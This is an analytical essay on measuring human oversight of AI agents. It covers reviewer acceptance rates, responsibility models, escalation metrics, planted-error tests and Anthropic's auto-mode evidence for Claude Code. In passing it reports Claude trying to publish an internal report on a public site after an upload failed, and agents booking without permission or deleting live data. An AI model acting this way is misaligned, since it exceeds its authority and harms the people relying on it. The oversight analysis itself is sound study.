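Many users apparently did leave the tag off. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) gives LWN's count for version 7.3 of the kernel, in which 1,884 of 18,533 changes, about 10%, carried the tag. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use AI. His figure counts contributors rather than changes, and a contributor may use AI for only some patches, but LWN also thought that the real share of AI-assisted work was much higher than 10%.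 An AI-assisted share calculated from the kernel's history would mostly measure who had read the rule and was willing to follow it. Torvalds thought many people were ashamed to admit that they used AI.

On 8 October the maintainers agreed at their annual summit to drop the tag. Kroah-Hartman had by then come to support removing it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). When the developer Laurent Pinchart argued that the project still needed clear expectations about AI, Torvalds replied sarcastically that Pinchart should stop using compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Torvalds cared whether developers understood their code, whatever tools they had used.

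The comparison with compilers is only partly convincing, because a compiler translates a program that someone has already specified in detail, whereas an AI agent may choose the design. Torvalds's test of understanding is better than counting lines, but maintainers can't observe understanding directly. They have to infer it from the patch and from how its author answers questions.

Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. Summit attendees suggested putting this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, instead of the permanent record of changes. Reviewers would have the information when they need it, but anyone later comparing AI-assisted and unassisted code would have to search old emails for it.

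Thomas Gleixner, another maintainer, half-joked at the summit that the kernel should instead have a "Not-assisted-by" tag. That would make AI assistance the norm and unaided human work the exception to record. Arnd Bergmann said it would be useful for deciding whom to spend time helping.

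## What would have to be measured to show who decided?

To find out whether a reviewer's judgement made any difference to what went live, someone has to know which of the AI's proposals were wrong and what the reviewer did with them. Sign-offs and edit rates can't show this. A sign-off on a kernel patch records who will answer for it, and an edit rate counts what people changed.

### Two reviewers, one acceptance rate

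Three quantities determine how often a reviewer accepts an AI system's proposals. Let p be the share of proposals that are wrong, and c the chance that the reviewer rejects a wrong one. (In the disengagement formula, c was similarly the share of problems that a safety driver catches.) Let f now be the chance that the reviewer rejects a right one. Then

acceptance rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − c)

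If p is the share of proposals that are wrong, f the share of right proposals the reviewer rejects, and c the share of wrong proposals the reviewer catches, then accepted right proposals are (1 − p)(1 − f) of all proposals and accepted wrong ones are p(1 − c). For example, two reviewers might each receive 10,000 proposals, 500 of them wrong.

| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
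| Wrong proposals rejected, out of 500 | 450 (c = 90%) | 25 (c = 5%) |
| Right proposals rejected, out of 9,500 | 50 (f = 0.5%) | 475 (f = 5%) |
| Proposals accepted | 9,500 (95%) | 9,500 (95%) |
| Errors let through | 50 | 475 |

The inattentive reviewer rejects 5% of the right proposals and 5% of the wrong ones, about what they would get by rejecting every twentieth proposal without reading any. They let through more than nine times as many errors as the careful reviewer, but a manager who sees only the acceptance rate can't tell the two reviewers apart.

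The formula can also be written as

acceptance rate = 1 − f − p(c − f)

When c equals f, the last term is zero, so the AI's error rate does not affect the result. With the inattentive reviewer, the AI could get half its proposals wrong and the acceptance rate would still be 95%.

A rising acceptance rate is just as ambiguous. If the AI improves until only 200 of its 10,000 proposals are wrong, and the careful reviewer works as before, the rate rises to 97.7% and 20 errors get through. If the AI stays the same and the reviewer gets tired and catches only 180 of the 500 errors, the rate also rises to 97.7%, but 320 errors get through.

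An expert can tell the two reviewers apart with fairly little work by rechecking 400 randomly chosen accepted proposals from each, which should turn up about 2 errors for the careful reviewer and about 20 for the inattentive one. Estimating c takes more work, because the expert also has to check the 500 proposals the careful reviewer rejected to learn that 450 of them were wrong. The estimate would still be imprecise. Finding 2 errors in a sample of 400 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with 6 to 170 errors among all 9,500 accepted proposals, so the careful reviewer's c could be between about 73% and 99%.

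Each check produces what researchers call a truth label, an independent judgement of whether the proposal was right. These labels take a lot of work to produce. Checking 900 proposals adds 9% to the work of reviewing 10,000 if the expert is as quick as the reviewer, and a good expert will probably be slower. Some faults show up only months later. A rejected code change never runs in the live product, so nobody sees what it would have done there.

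### How much of the outcome came from the person?

Even exact values of c and f would show only how well a reviewer separates right from wrong. Douer and Meyer were after something else, the person's share in determining the outcome. The formula in their Responsibility Quantification model is

human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, such as whether a bank grants a loan. Y stands for everything the automation contributed, including the information it gathered, its analysis and the action it selected. H is entropy, a measure of how hard something is to predict. For an outcome whose possible values have probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on,

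H = −(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + …)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain result has an entropy of 0. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows Y. Douer and Meyer attribute this uncertainty to the human, so the human share is 0 if the automation's variables fully predict the outcome and 1 if they don't help to predict it at all.

Suppose an AI recommends granting half of all loans and refusing the other half, and a bank employee follows it 97% of the time either way. The bank then grants half the loans, so the uncertainty about the outcome, H(Z), is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the outcome with 97% confidence, which leaves an uncertainty of −(0.97 log₂ 0.97 + 0.03 log₂ 0.03), or about 0.19 bits. The human share is therefore 0.19, well above the override rate of 3%, because the formula gives extra weight to rare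 reversals, which are hard to predict.

In the 1,000-change log, the reviewer also approved 97%. But a coding agent only proposes changes and never recommends rejecting one. If the log records only that the agent made a proposal, Y has the same value every time and can't help predict Z. H(Z|Y) and H(Z) are then both 0.19 bits, so the human share is 1.

The reviewer decided whether each change went live, so a share of 1 has some basis. But the agent chose what was in the changes, and a log of approvals and rejections does not record that. Recording more about the agent could change the score greatly. If the log included the agent's stated confidence, and the reviewer had rejected exactly the 30 changes with the lowest confidence, Y would predict every decision and the share would fall from 1 to 0.

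Random disagreement raises the human share. If the bank employee reverses a random 10% of the AI's recommendations and follows the rest, the share rises from 0.19 to 0.47. An employee who ignores the AI and tosses a coin gets a share of 1. An employee who reverses every recommendation gets 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the outcome perfectly.

The careful and the inattentive reviewer would also get identical scores. Suppose the AI recommends yes and no equally often, 500 of its 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and each reviewer reverses 500 of them, spread evenly over yes and no. Each reviewer then has a human share of 0.29. The careful reviewer leaves 100 wrong outcomes, 50 missed errors and 50 new ones. The inattentive reviewer leaves 950, nearly twice the 500 there would be without any review.

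Douer and Meyer did not design the score to measure the quality of decisions. Their calculations assume a perfectly rational person who knows how reliable the automation is, so any disagreement with it reflects what the person has seen. An analyst who applies the formula to a company's logs can't rely on that assumption and needs truth labels to tell whether a disagreement reflects judgement or noise.

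### An imaginary weapon and two experiments

Douer and Meyer applied the model to an imaginary weapon system that classifies everything it detects as either a target or "noise" (something that resembles a target). A human operator also examines each object and makes the final decision. The operator's share of responsibility depends mainly on sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from noise. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share drops below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero. If the machine is less than a third as sensitive, the operator has nearly the full share. When the two are about equally sensitive, the operator's share is roughly 40 to 60% if both are good at the task, and higher if both are poor, because a poor machine's classifications give the operator little reason to change their mind.

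These numbers come from an example in which 20% of the objects are targets and the machine is set to weigh mistakes as the operator does. If the machine's settings differ enough from the operator's priorities, the operator's share can rise from under 10% to between 40 and 50%, even when the machine is three times as sensitive. An operator who thinks a wrongful strike is far worse than the machine's settings imply would therefore still have substantial influence over the decision.

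The formula gives the same human share whether the weapon fires only after the operator approves or fires unless the operator objects. An approval rate would make the operator the default actor in the first design, while a veto rate would make the machine the default actor in the second. Ignoring this difference is attractive if the aim is to escape the framing of a metric, but it follows from assuming a perfectly rational operator. A tired operator might do nothing in both cases, and the weapon would fire only in the second.

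Douer and Meyer conclude from these results that people contribute significantly only when they can add something the automation lacks. They expect that as machines improve, requiring a human in the loop will produce operators who satisfy a regulation without affecting the result. That is a serious warning, but the score averages over all decisions without weighting them by what is at stake. An operator who prevents an attack on a hospital by reversing one recommendation in 10,000 would have a share of about 0.001 if the machine recommends firing and holding fire equally often.

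*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tests the model in two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with help from systems of varying quality. It compares the share of responsibility the model predicted for each participant with the share their behaviour showed and the share they felt they had. The predictions correlated strongly with both.

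The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better system to help them. They relied on it less than they should have, which gave them a larger share than the model predicted, so in this case a higher human share indicated a worse decision-maker. Both experiments also used a simple task with known answers and a system that only had to pick one of two categories, which is much simpler than what an agent does when it rewrites five files. The control-room demonstration in *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) is also only a proof of concept, and the paper calls for tests on more complex automation.

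### A single event

An average share is not much use to someone investigating one accident. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) begin with the Swiss bank UBS's loss of more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011. A later inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its risk systems, and the bank's chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to leave their jobs after ignoring a warning that turns out to be right, given how many such warnings are false.

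For repeated work, they calculate the same entropy ratio from past records. This is valid only while the person and the system behave consistently, so an analyst has to leave out periods when the person was still learning or tired. A single event provides no frequencies from which to calculate entropy. If the system acted entirely on its own, as when a car brakes automatically in an emergency, they set the human contribution to zero. They propose two other measures for cases in which a person chose the action.

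One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. The analyst works out what a rational person would have believed from the system's information alone, from their own information alone, and from both together, and then calculates

information share = D(both, system) / [D(both, system) + D(both, own)]

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose a fraud warning by itself would make a banker think fraud 50% likely, the banker's knowledge of the trader would suggest 2%, and the two together 15%. The combined belief is nearer to the one based on the banker's own knowledge, and the banker's information share comes out at about 0.6.

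The other measure scores how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew. It equals 1 if they chose the action with the highest expected benefit, and it shrinks exponentially as the expected benefit of their choice falls further below that maximum. A gap of 2 units gives a score of 0.14. In a unit ten times as large, the same gap would be 0.2 and the score 0.82. Two analysts who agreed on every fact about the UBS warning could therefore report very different scores if they used different units.

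The school bus in Austin shows how hard it would be to apply the information share. Waymo's remote assistant saw the scene through the car's equipment and answered "No" to the car's query about whether the bus had active signals. Someone would have to decide whether a picture from the car's camera counts as the system's information or becomes the assistant's own once the assistant has looked at it. That decision could move the assistant's share from near 0 to near 1. Still, to calculate the share, investigators would have to establish what the assistant could see, which a tally of wrong answers does not record.

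### What happened to each piece of work?

Companies could start by recording what happened to each piece of work their agents produced, which is much simpler than measuring entropy. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026), a consultant's proposal for measuring how organisations take up AI, suggests five categories. The last column of the table shows what each category would still leave unknown.

| What happened to the work | Who had the final say | What remains unknown |
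|---|---|---|
| The agent finished it and nobody reviewed it | The agent, within limits that people set | Whether anyone intended to skip the review |
| A person reviewed and accepted it | The reviewer | Whether the reviewer read it |
| A person overrode it | The person | Whether the agent had been right |
| The agent escalated it to a person | The person who received it | Whether the agent needed to ask |
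| Someone or something abandoned it midway | Unclear | Why the work stopped |

These categories would already improve on some published figures. For instance, Google DeepMind's "autonomous" code changes could fall under the first row or the second. Young also notes that the same count can be good or bad depending on the design. A lot of unreviewed work may mean that people are bypassing review if the system was built for human review, or that the system is working if it was built for autonomy.

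Young is particularly worried about rubber-stamping, which would appear as a high rate of unreviewed completion while reviews become rarer. An ordinary usage dashboard would make such a team look successful because it has few escalations and no overrides. But this pattern appears only when people skip reviews. The inattentive reviewer in the 10,000-proposal example opens every proposal and clicks a button, so their 9,500 acceptances belong in the second row, along with the careful reviewer's.

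Nobody has tested the five categories. Young tested the wider framework on simulated groups of employees, but offers the categories only as a specification. To detect an override, software has to link a person's later action to the agent's earlier output, and many systems don't record that link. Young also found no typical rates for comparison. The nearest figures came from different settings. Clinicians dismiss about 90% of pop-up alerts, and vendors claim that AI customer-service agents resolve 40 to 85% of cases by themselves, though they define "resolve" inconsistently.

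### Did the agent ask when it should have?

Escalation should be measured separately, because an agent that decides when to ask a person also decides how much that person gets to decide. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) defines several measures of it. Its running example is an agent that rebooks business trips. The agent may change a domestic flight by itself if the new fare is at most $200 higher and the cabin stays the same, and it must ask a person about anything else.

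Suppose the agent handles 1,000 rebookings, 100 of which need approval. It asks about 80 of these, books the other 20 without permission, and asks about 70 more that it could have booked alone.

- Escalation recall is the share of cases needing approval in which the agent asked before acting, here 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Escalation precision is the share of requests in which the human review changed the outcome or confirmed that approval was necessary. If the reviewers change nothing in the 70 needless requests, it is 80 of 150, or 53%.
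- The false-autonomy rate is the share of unauthorised actions that the agent carried out without asking, here 20 of 100, or 20%.
- The over-escalation rate is the share of all cases in which the agent asked needlessly, here 70 of 1,000, or 7%.

The denominator matters here too. A vendor who divided the 20 unauthorised bookings by all 1,000 cases could advertise a false-autonomy rate of 2%.

Recall is the most valuable of the four because it covers the times when the agent should have asked and didn't, as with the construction zones that Waymo's cars failed to recognise. But to calculate it, someone has to find the cases in which nothing seemed to happen and judge whether the agent had the authority to act. Armesto and Kolb assume an "oracle" that knows the answer. In a real company, this would be a person applying a travel policy, and people would probably disagree about the difficult cases.

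None of the four metrics measures how attentive the reviewer was. If the reviewer approves all 80 necessary requests without reading them, the precision is still 53%, because the agent was right to ask. Armesto and Kolb suggest also tracking the seconds of human time per authorised action, which might reveal a reviewer who spends two seconds on each one.

Any one of these rates is easy to game. An agent that asks about everything has perfect recall and no false autonomy, but its users will soon stop reading the requests. Armesto and Kolb therefore want false autonomy and over-escalation reported together. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, although it outlines a pilot covering software changes, travel or purchasing, and customer support or compliance. Both disclose that they are executives at a company that develops related software.

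### Scoring the person and the AI together

Another approach is to score the agent, reviewer and rules together. In *READY or Not*, a study from the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask how much human review an agent needs for the whole system to reach a required success rate.

They tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit cases. In a typical case, the agent searched a patient's record to establish whether the patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, then gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Under the review policy, the hospital would accept verdicts above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a clinician. The system's overall reliability is then

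(share accepted × agent's success on those) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success on those)

The team chose each system's threshold on 375 of the cases and tested it on the other 375. A system qualified at a target of 76% only if the lower end of its confidence range reached 76%, which made it less likely to qualify by luck.

| System | Correct without review | Sent to a clinician | Estimated reliability | Lowest reviewer success at which it still qualifies |
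|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | Did not qualify at any level |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to when it was wrong, so the policy could send clinicians the right cases. An accuracy score for the agent alone would not have shown this difference. But the size of the gap depends partly on which thresholds were available. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate, yet the one with the better confidence signal needed nearly twice as much review because its nearest workable threshold was stricter than necessary.

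No clinician reviewed anything in this study. Chatrath and colleagues explicitly assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right. Because the study didn't measure this accuracy, which distinguishes careful reviewers from inattentive ones, it can't show how much real reviewers would contribute. If clinicians approved every verdict without looking, the whole system would be no more accurate than the agent alone, and both Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 would miss the target.

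The last column best addresses this problem because it turns the assumption into a condition that a hospital could check before relying on the result. If the hospital's clinicians were right in only 75% of the cases they reviewed, Sonnet 5 would still qualify but GPT-5.4 would not.

Gemini-3.1-Pro shows how a joint score can hide a weak system. It stated only five different levels of confidence, and no threshold short of reviewing everything met the team's requirement. Its reliability of 90%, the highest in the table, is therefore the assumed success rate of the clinicians. A buyer who saw only the joint score would choose this agent, even though it saved no human review. Chatrath and colleagues note that reviewing everything is "not a deployment" and recommend comparing systems by how much review they need.

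The cases also show that truth labels can be hard to define. For 150 of the 750 cases, the reference answer was that the question could not be settled, either because the record lacked the data or because the medical evidence was ambiguous. An agent was marked correct only if it gave that answer.

### What changes when the person is there?

The most direct way to find out whether a person made a difference is to repeat the task without them. This is impossible on the road once a safety driver has braked, but software tasks are easier to restart. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had five language models attempt 397 tasks in six fields, once alone and once with a human partner who could supply information, comment on drafts and approve or forbid actions. Its rescue rate is the share of tasks the model failed alone that it completed with the partner.

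Another language model, GPT-4.1, played the human partner. The table covers the runs in which GPT-4.1 was also the agent. The last column is calculated from the percentages that Wu and colleagues published.

| Field | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with partner | Failures rescued | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 30 | 4 | 20 | 17 of 26 (65%) | 1 of 4 |
| Coding | 115 | 45 | 60 | 24 of 70 (34%) | 9 of 45 |
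| Bargaining | 27 | 2 | 9 | 7 of 25 (28%) | 0 of 2 |
| Retail | 94 | 32 | 40 | 16 of 62 (26%) | 8 of 32 |
| Airline | 31 | 5 | 3 | 2 of 26 (8%) | 4 of 5 |
| Telecom | 100 | 2 | 9 | 7 of 98 (7%) | 0 of 2 |

In the airline tasks, the rescue rate was positive even though the agent solved fewer tasks with its partner than without. The rate counts the two tasks the partner rescued but omits the four that the agent solved alone and failed with the partner. A rescue rate has the same bias as a disengagement rate with the roles reversed, because it records when the person helped and leaves out when they got in the way. Reporting both rescues and losses would fix this. Each task ran only once per setting, so some of the rescues and losses may be due to chance.

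The rescue rate also depends on both members of the pair. Averaged over the six fields, the rate was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 0.5% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, although GPT-4.1 played the partner for both. Llama had the same partner but could rarely use its help, so a manager who took 0.5% as a measure of the human contribution would blame the partner for Llama's failures.

In the customer-service tasks, "failing alone" is partly a result of the task design. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the user holds key information in the retail, telecom and airline tasks. An agent that can't ask which flight the customer wants is likely to book the wrong one, and the user then "rescues" it by answering an ordinary question. The user's answer does help cause the correct booking, but giving it is different from catching a mistake.

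Simulated people make such tests affordable. In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that AI researchers should put much more effort into evaluating people and AI together. They accept simulated partners for quick screening but warn that these probably understate human biases, fatigue and the variety of real users. Boredom may be what makes c fall, and a simulated reviewer doesn't get bored after 9,000 proposals, so a simulated test could miss the fall.

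### Planting errors

For work in which an AI decides and a person supervises, Kulveit and colleagues recommend prioritising the error detection rate (c). An organisation can measure c directly by mixing, say, 100 deliberately wrong proposals in with the 10,000 real ones and counting how many of them the reviewer rejects. The careful reviewer should reject about 90 of the 100, and the inattentive one about 5.

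Estimating the other quantities also takes less work with planted errors. Suppose the careful reviewer catches 90 of the 100 planted errors, and an expert finds that 450 of the 500 real proposals the reviewer rejected were wrong. If the reviewer also catches 90% of real errors, there were about 500 real errors and about 50 got through. Nobody has to check the 9,500 accepted proposals. With 100 planted errors the estimate is still rough, with a 95% range of about 23 to 96 missed errors, but auditing 400 accepted proposals gives a much wider range of 6 to 170.

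The estimate depends on the planted errors being as hard to spot as the real ones. A missing bracket is easy to plant and find, but everyone, including the person choosing what to plant, may overlook a discount that starts one cent too late. If the planted errors are too easy to find, c will be too high and the organisation will underestimate how many real errors it has missed. Reviewers who know about the test may also look harder while it lasts, or learn to recognise the planted errors. Someone also has to remove every planted error that reviewers miss before it reaches a customer, which is simple for a code change waiting to go live but impossible for a car in traffic.

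Even a perfect estimate of c measures only the reviewer's ability to stop bad proposals. Like an edit rate, it leaves out what people decided before the agent produced a draft.

### Why test the AI alone as well?

Kulveit and colleagues argue for testing people and AI together, partly because earlier research by Bansal and colleagues found that making an AI as accurate as possible can make the team worse, since people find it harder to predict when the AI will fail. They also argue that benchmarks influence what developers build, so tests of AI alone encourage systems that replace people. They would still keep those tests, and write that a self-driving car "absolutely needs robust, standalone evaluation" even though it operates among human drivers, fleet operators and people who may have to take over.

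In an invented example, one test car makes 100 dangerous mistakes in 10,000 miles, and its safety driver catches 99 of them. Another car makes 2 over the same distance, and its driver catches 1. Each pair leaves one mistake uncorrected, so a joint safety score would rank them equal. If the companies then removed the drivers, the first car would make 100 uncorrected mistakes every 10,000 miles and the second would make 2.

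Standalone tests are also worth keeping because they are quicker to run. Recruiting participants, getting ethical approval and measuring people's work all take far longer than running a benchmark, and the results vary with the participants' skill at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest standalone tests for every version of a system, simulated partners while developers refine how it works with people, and real participants when it is close to release.

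California's 50,000 supervised miles include any mistakes the safety drivers caught. Before a company removes those drivers, it therefore also needs to use simulated replays to estimate what its cars would have done without them.

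## Do these numbers change how people oversee AI?

In August 2026 Anthropic changed who checks the work of its coding agent, Claude Code, and gave an approval rate as one of its reasons. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and until then it asked for permission by default before it acted. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users granted 97% of these requests, and the company suspected that many users were clicking by reflex.

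From 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans started in "auto mode" unless the user had chosen otherwise. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks the ones it classes as risky. Enterprise customers still had to switch it on. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on the individual and team plans.

### Two readings of 97%

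The high approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests were safe and users were right to grant them, or that users had stopped looking and would have granted almost anything. Anthropic accepts that most requests probably concerned safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many people weren't reviewing each one.

The approval rate alone is poor evidence for that. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Users who refused every dangerous request would have an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points lower than users who approved them all, if both groups treated safe requests alike. Users refuse about 30 requests in every 1,000, so at least 29 of those would be safe requests. Users might have refused them because they wanted the agent to do something else.

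The announcement's figures on plan approval are more informative. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, 13 times the rejection rate for single requests. This suggests that users read the plans. It doesn't show that they catch dangerous ones, because a user may reject a plan if they prefer a different design.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a permission request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Given these settings, many users would realistically have had no check at all without an automated one. The 97% approval rate also excludes actions that no longer trigger a request. If users' rules mostly covered routine commands, the remaining requests were riskier than average,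 and the 97% rate is more worrying than it looks.

### One planted command

Anthropic also measured directly how often people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

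The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Tester approved | Tester refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked the command | 800 | 137 | 937 |
| Check allowed the command | 110 | 6 | 116 |
| Total | 910 | 143 | 1,053 |

If Anthropic had used both safeguards together, it would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The human reviewers would have had to answer every request to raise the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

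Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit or fatigue probably explains much of the drop. But people who click quickly also get through more requests, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. The announcement does not say how the researchers timed the planted command or whether they corrected for this possible difference.

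Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in the result. It reports that team and enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes offered for review). The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a sensible person might approve a command that they would refuse in their own code. But people who know that someone is evaluating them usually take more care. So the true figure for working programmers could be well above or below 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times as high to match the automated check.

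Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate, which is a more serious gap. A check that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones but been useless. The company reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, and it calls this evidence that the check is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The share of sessions with a block can't show this, because it includes sessions where the block was a mistake.

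Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, where users, unlike testers, had something at stake. An AI model checked each session for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It found serious harm of this kind, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

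These are percentages of flagged sessions, though, and the announcement omits how often each kind was flagged. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode overall. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the type of work. There is fairly strong evidence that people rarely notice a dangerous command among routine ones, but weaker evidence that auto mode causes less harm in practice.

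### Stop asking, or ask about bigger things?

If people approve nearly everything, a company can stop asking them, or it can ask less often and about more important things. Anthropic mostly chose to stop asking. The agent may still ask for the user's approval after a block, and the company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that run a live product).

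The 39% rejection rate for plans is the best argument for asking people to review larger decisions rather than single commands. One plan can cover dozens of commands, so a person who changes it probably has more influence than someone who refuses one command. But Anthropic reports no experiment that showed testers only a few important requests. Its testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much time to get bored, so reducing the number of requests might not be enough.

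Approving a plan also can't protect against something the agent improvises later. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Someone who had approved a plan to "upload the report" would have had no reason to expect Claude to try publishing it.

Anthropic does not say in the announcement who is responsible for a harmful action that the check allows and no person approved. Under the old default, a user had at least clicked to approve each command, although 910 testers' clicks in the experiment were approvals of dangerous commands. The user's role is now to review high-stakes changes, but they may not be asked to do so when a review is needed.

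Anthropic used the approval rate to justify the new default, but it is less clear whether the rate caused the change. The company also wanted agents to work for longer without interruption, and the experiment would have been a better argument even if nobody had calculated the 97%. The rate may have led the company to run the experiment, or it may have made it easier to explain a change the company already wanted.

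The change also makes the approval rate less useful, because it will cover only the requests that still reach a person. If Anthropic instead reports the share of actions blocked, that rate will measure how often the automated check stops an agent that acts by default, and it will no longer include people's decisions.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Six months earlier, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had described how people supervised Claude Code under the old default. Some of its measures seem to show oversight declining, while another seems to show it increasing. In this study, a "turn" lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

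| Measure | Starting point | Later point | Apparent change in oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20%, for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions | Less |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5%, for users with around 10 sessions | About 9%, for experienced users | More |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4, in August 2025 | 3.3, in December 2025 | Less |

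The first two measures record interventions at different moments. If an agent is about to delete the wrong folder, a new user might refuse the permission request, while an experienced user who has turned on auto-approval might see the mistake coming and stop the agent. Both users decided to prevent the deletion, but the log records a refusal for the first and an interruption for the second. Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they oversee the agent, from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

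That explanation is plausible, but an interruption isn't necessarily a safety check. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for interruptions. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

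A rate per turn also doesn't account for how much the agent does in each turn. If new users' turns averaged 5 actions and experienced users' turns averaged 15, interruption rates of 5% and 9% would equal 1.0 and 0.6 interruptions per 100 actions. Experienced users would interrupt the agent less often per action, even though their published rate is nearly double that of new users.

The figures for Anthropic's staff cover different people and are counted per session. The staff may have intervened less because Claude Code made fewer mistakes or because they became less watchful. Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which makes the first explanation more likely, but Claude itself classified which tasks had succeeded.

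Anthropic acknowledged that its default settings had affected these results, since new users had to approve each action until they changed the settings. The August change reversed that default. If Anthropic repeated the study today, auto-approval among new users would probably jump, even if they trusted the agent no more than earlier users did.

Anthropic used the February findings to argue against laws that would make people approve every action an agent takes, which it said would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The later experiment with planted commands supports that argument. Anthropic's alternative is to make sure that people can monitor an agent and intervene when it matters, but neither publication reports a test of how many dangerous actions people catch this way. Researchers could test this by planting a dangerous action in an auto-approved session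 and checking whether the user stops the agent in time.

People may also be less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic studied activity on its API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. It found some form of human involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement when there was none.

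### A target for agreeing with the algorithm

Managers at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, set staff a target for keeping close to an algorithm's predictions. naviHealth manages nursing-home stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay by comparing them with similar past patients.

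Ross and Herman (2023), reporting for the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents that set out the target. In 2022 case managers had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, and for 2023 naviHealth tightened this to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays could be no more than 101 days.

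Suppose one of the ten catches pneumonia and needs eight extra days. The case manager then has to save seven days on the other nine to meet the target. The 2023 figure also included "short stays", some of which end because the patient has to return to hospital. If another patient with a predicted stay of ten days gets worse and returns to hospital after three, the case manager saves those seven days and meets the target, even though both patients did worse than expected.

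The algorithm is the default actor in this metric, and each extra day counts against the employee who allows it. Koopman imagined safety drivers who hold back from taking over because their employer wants good figures. naviHealth wrote a similar incentive into its performance goals. Former case managers told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target. One of them, Amber Lynch, said she lost her job for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals that included the length-of-stay target.

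UnitedHealth told Ross and Herman that naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave employees incentives to do so. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to individual patients' care.

Patients and their families have since sued, arguing that the insurer broke its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group gives its fullest reply on the targets in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The company states that only physicians, called medical directors, can deny coverage, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. It argues that care coordinators' performance metrics are irrelevant because the coordinators, whom Ross and Herman call case managers, can approve a longer stay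 but cannot refuse one.

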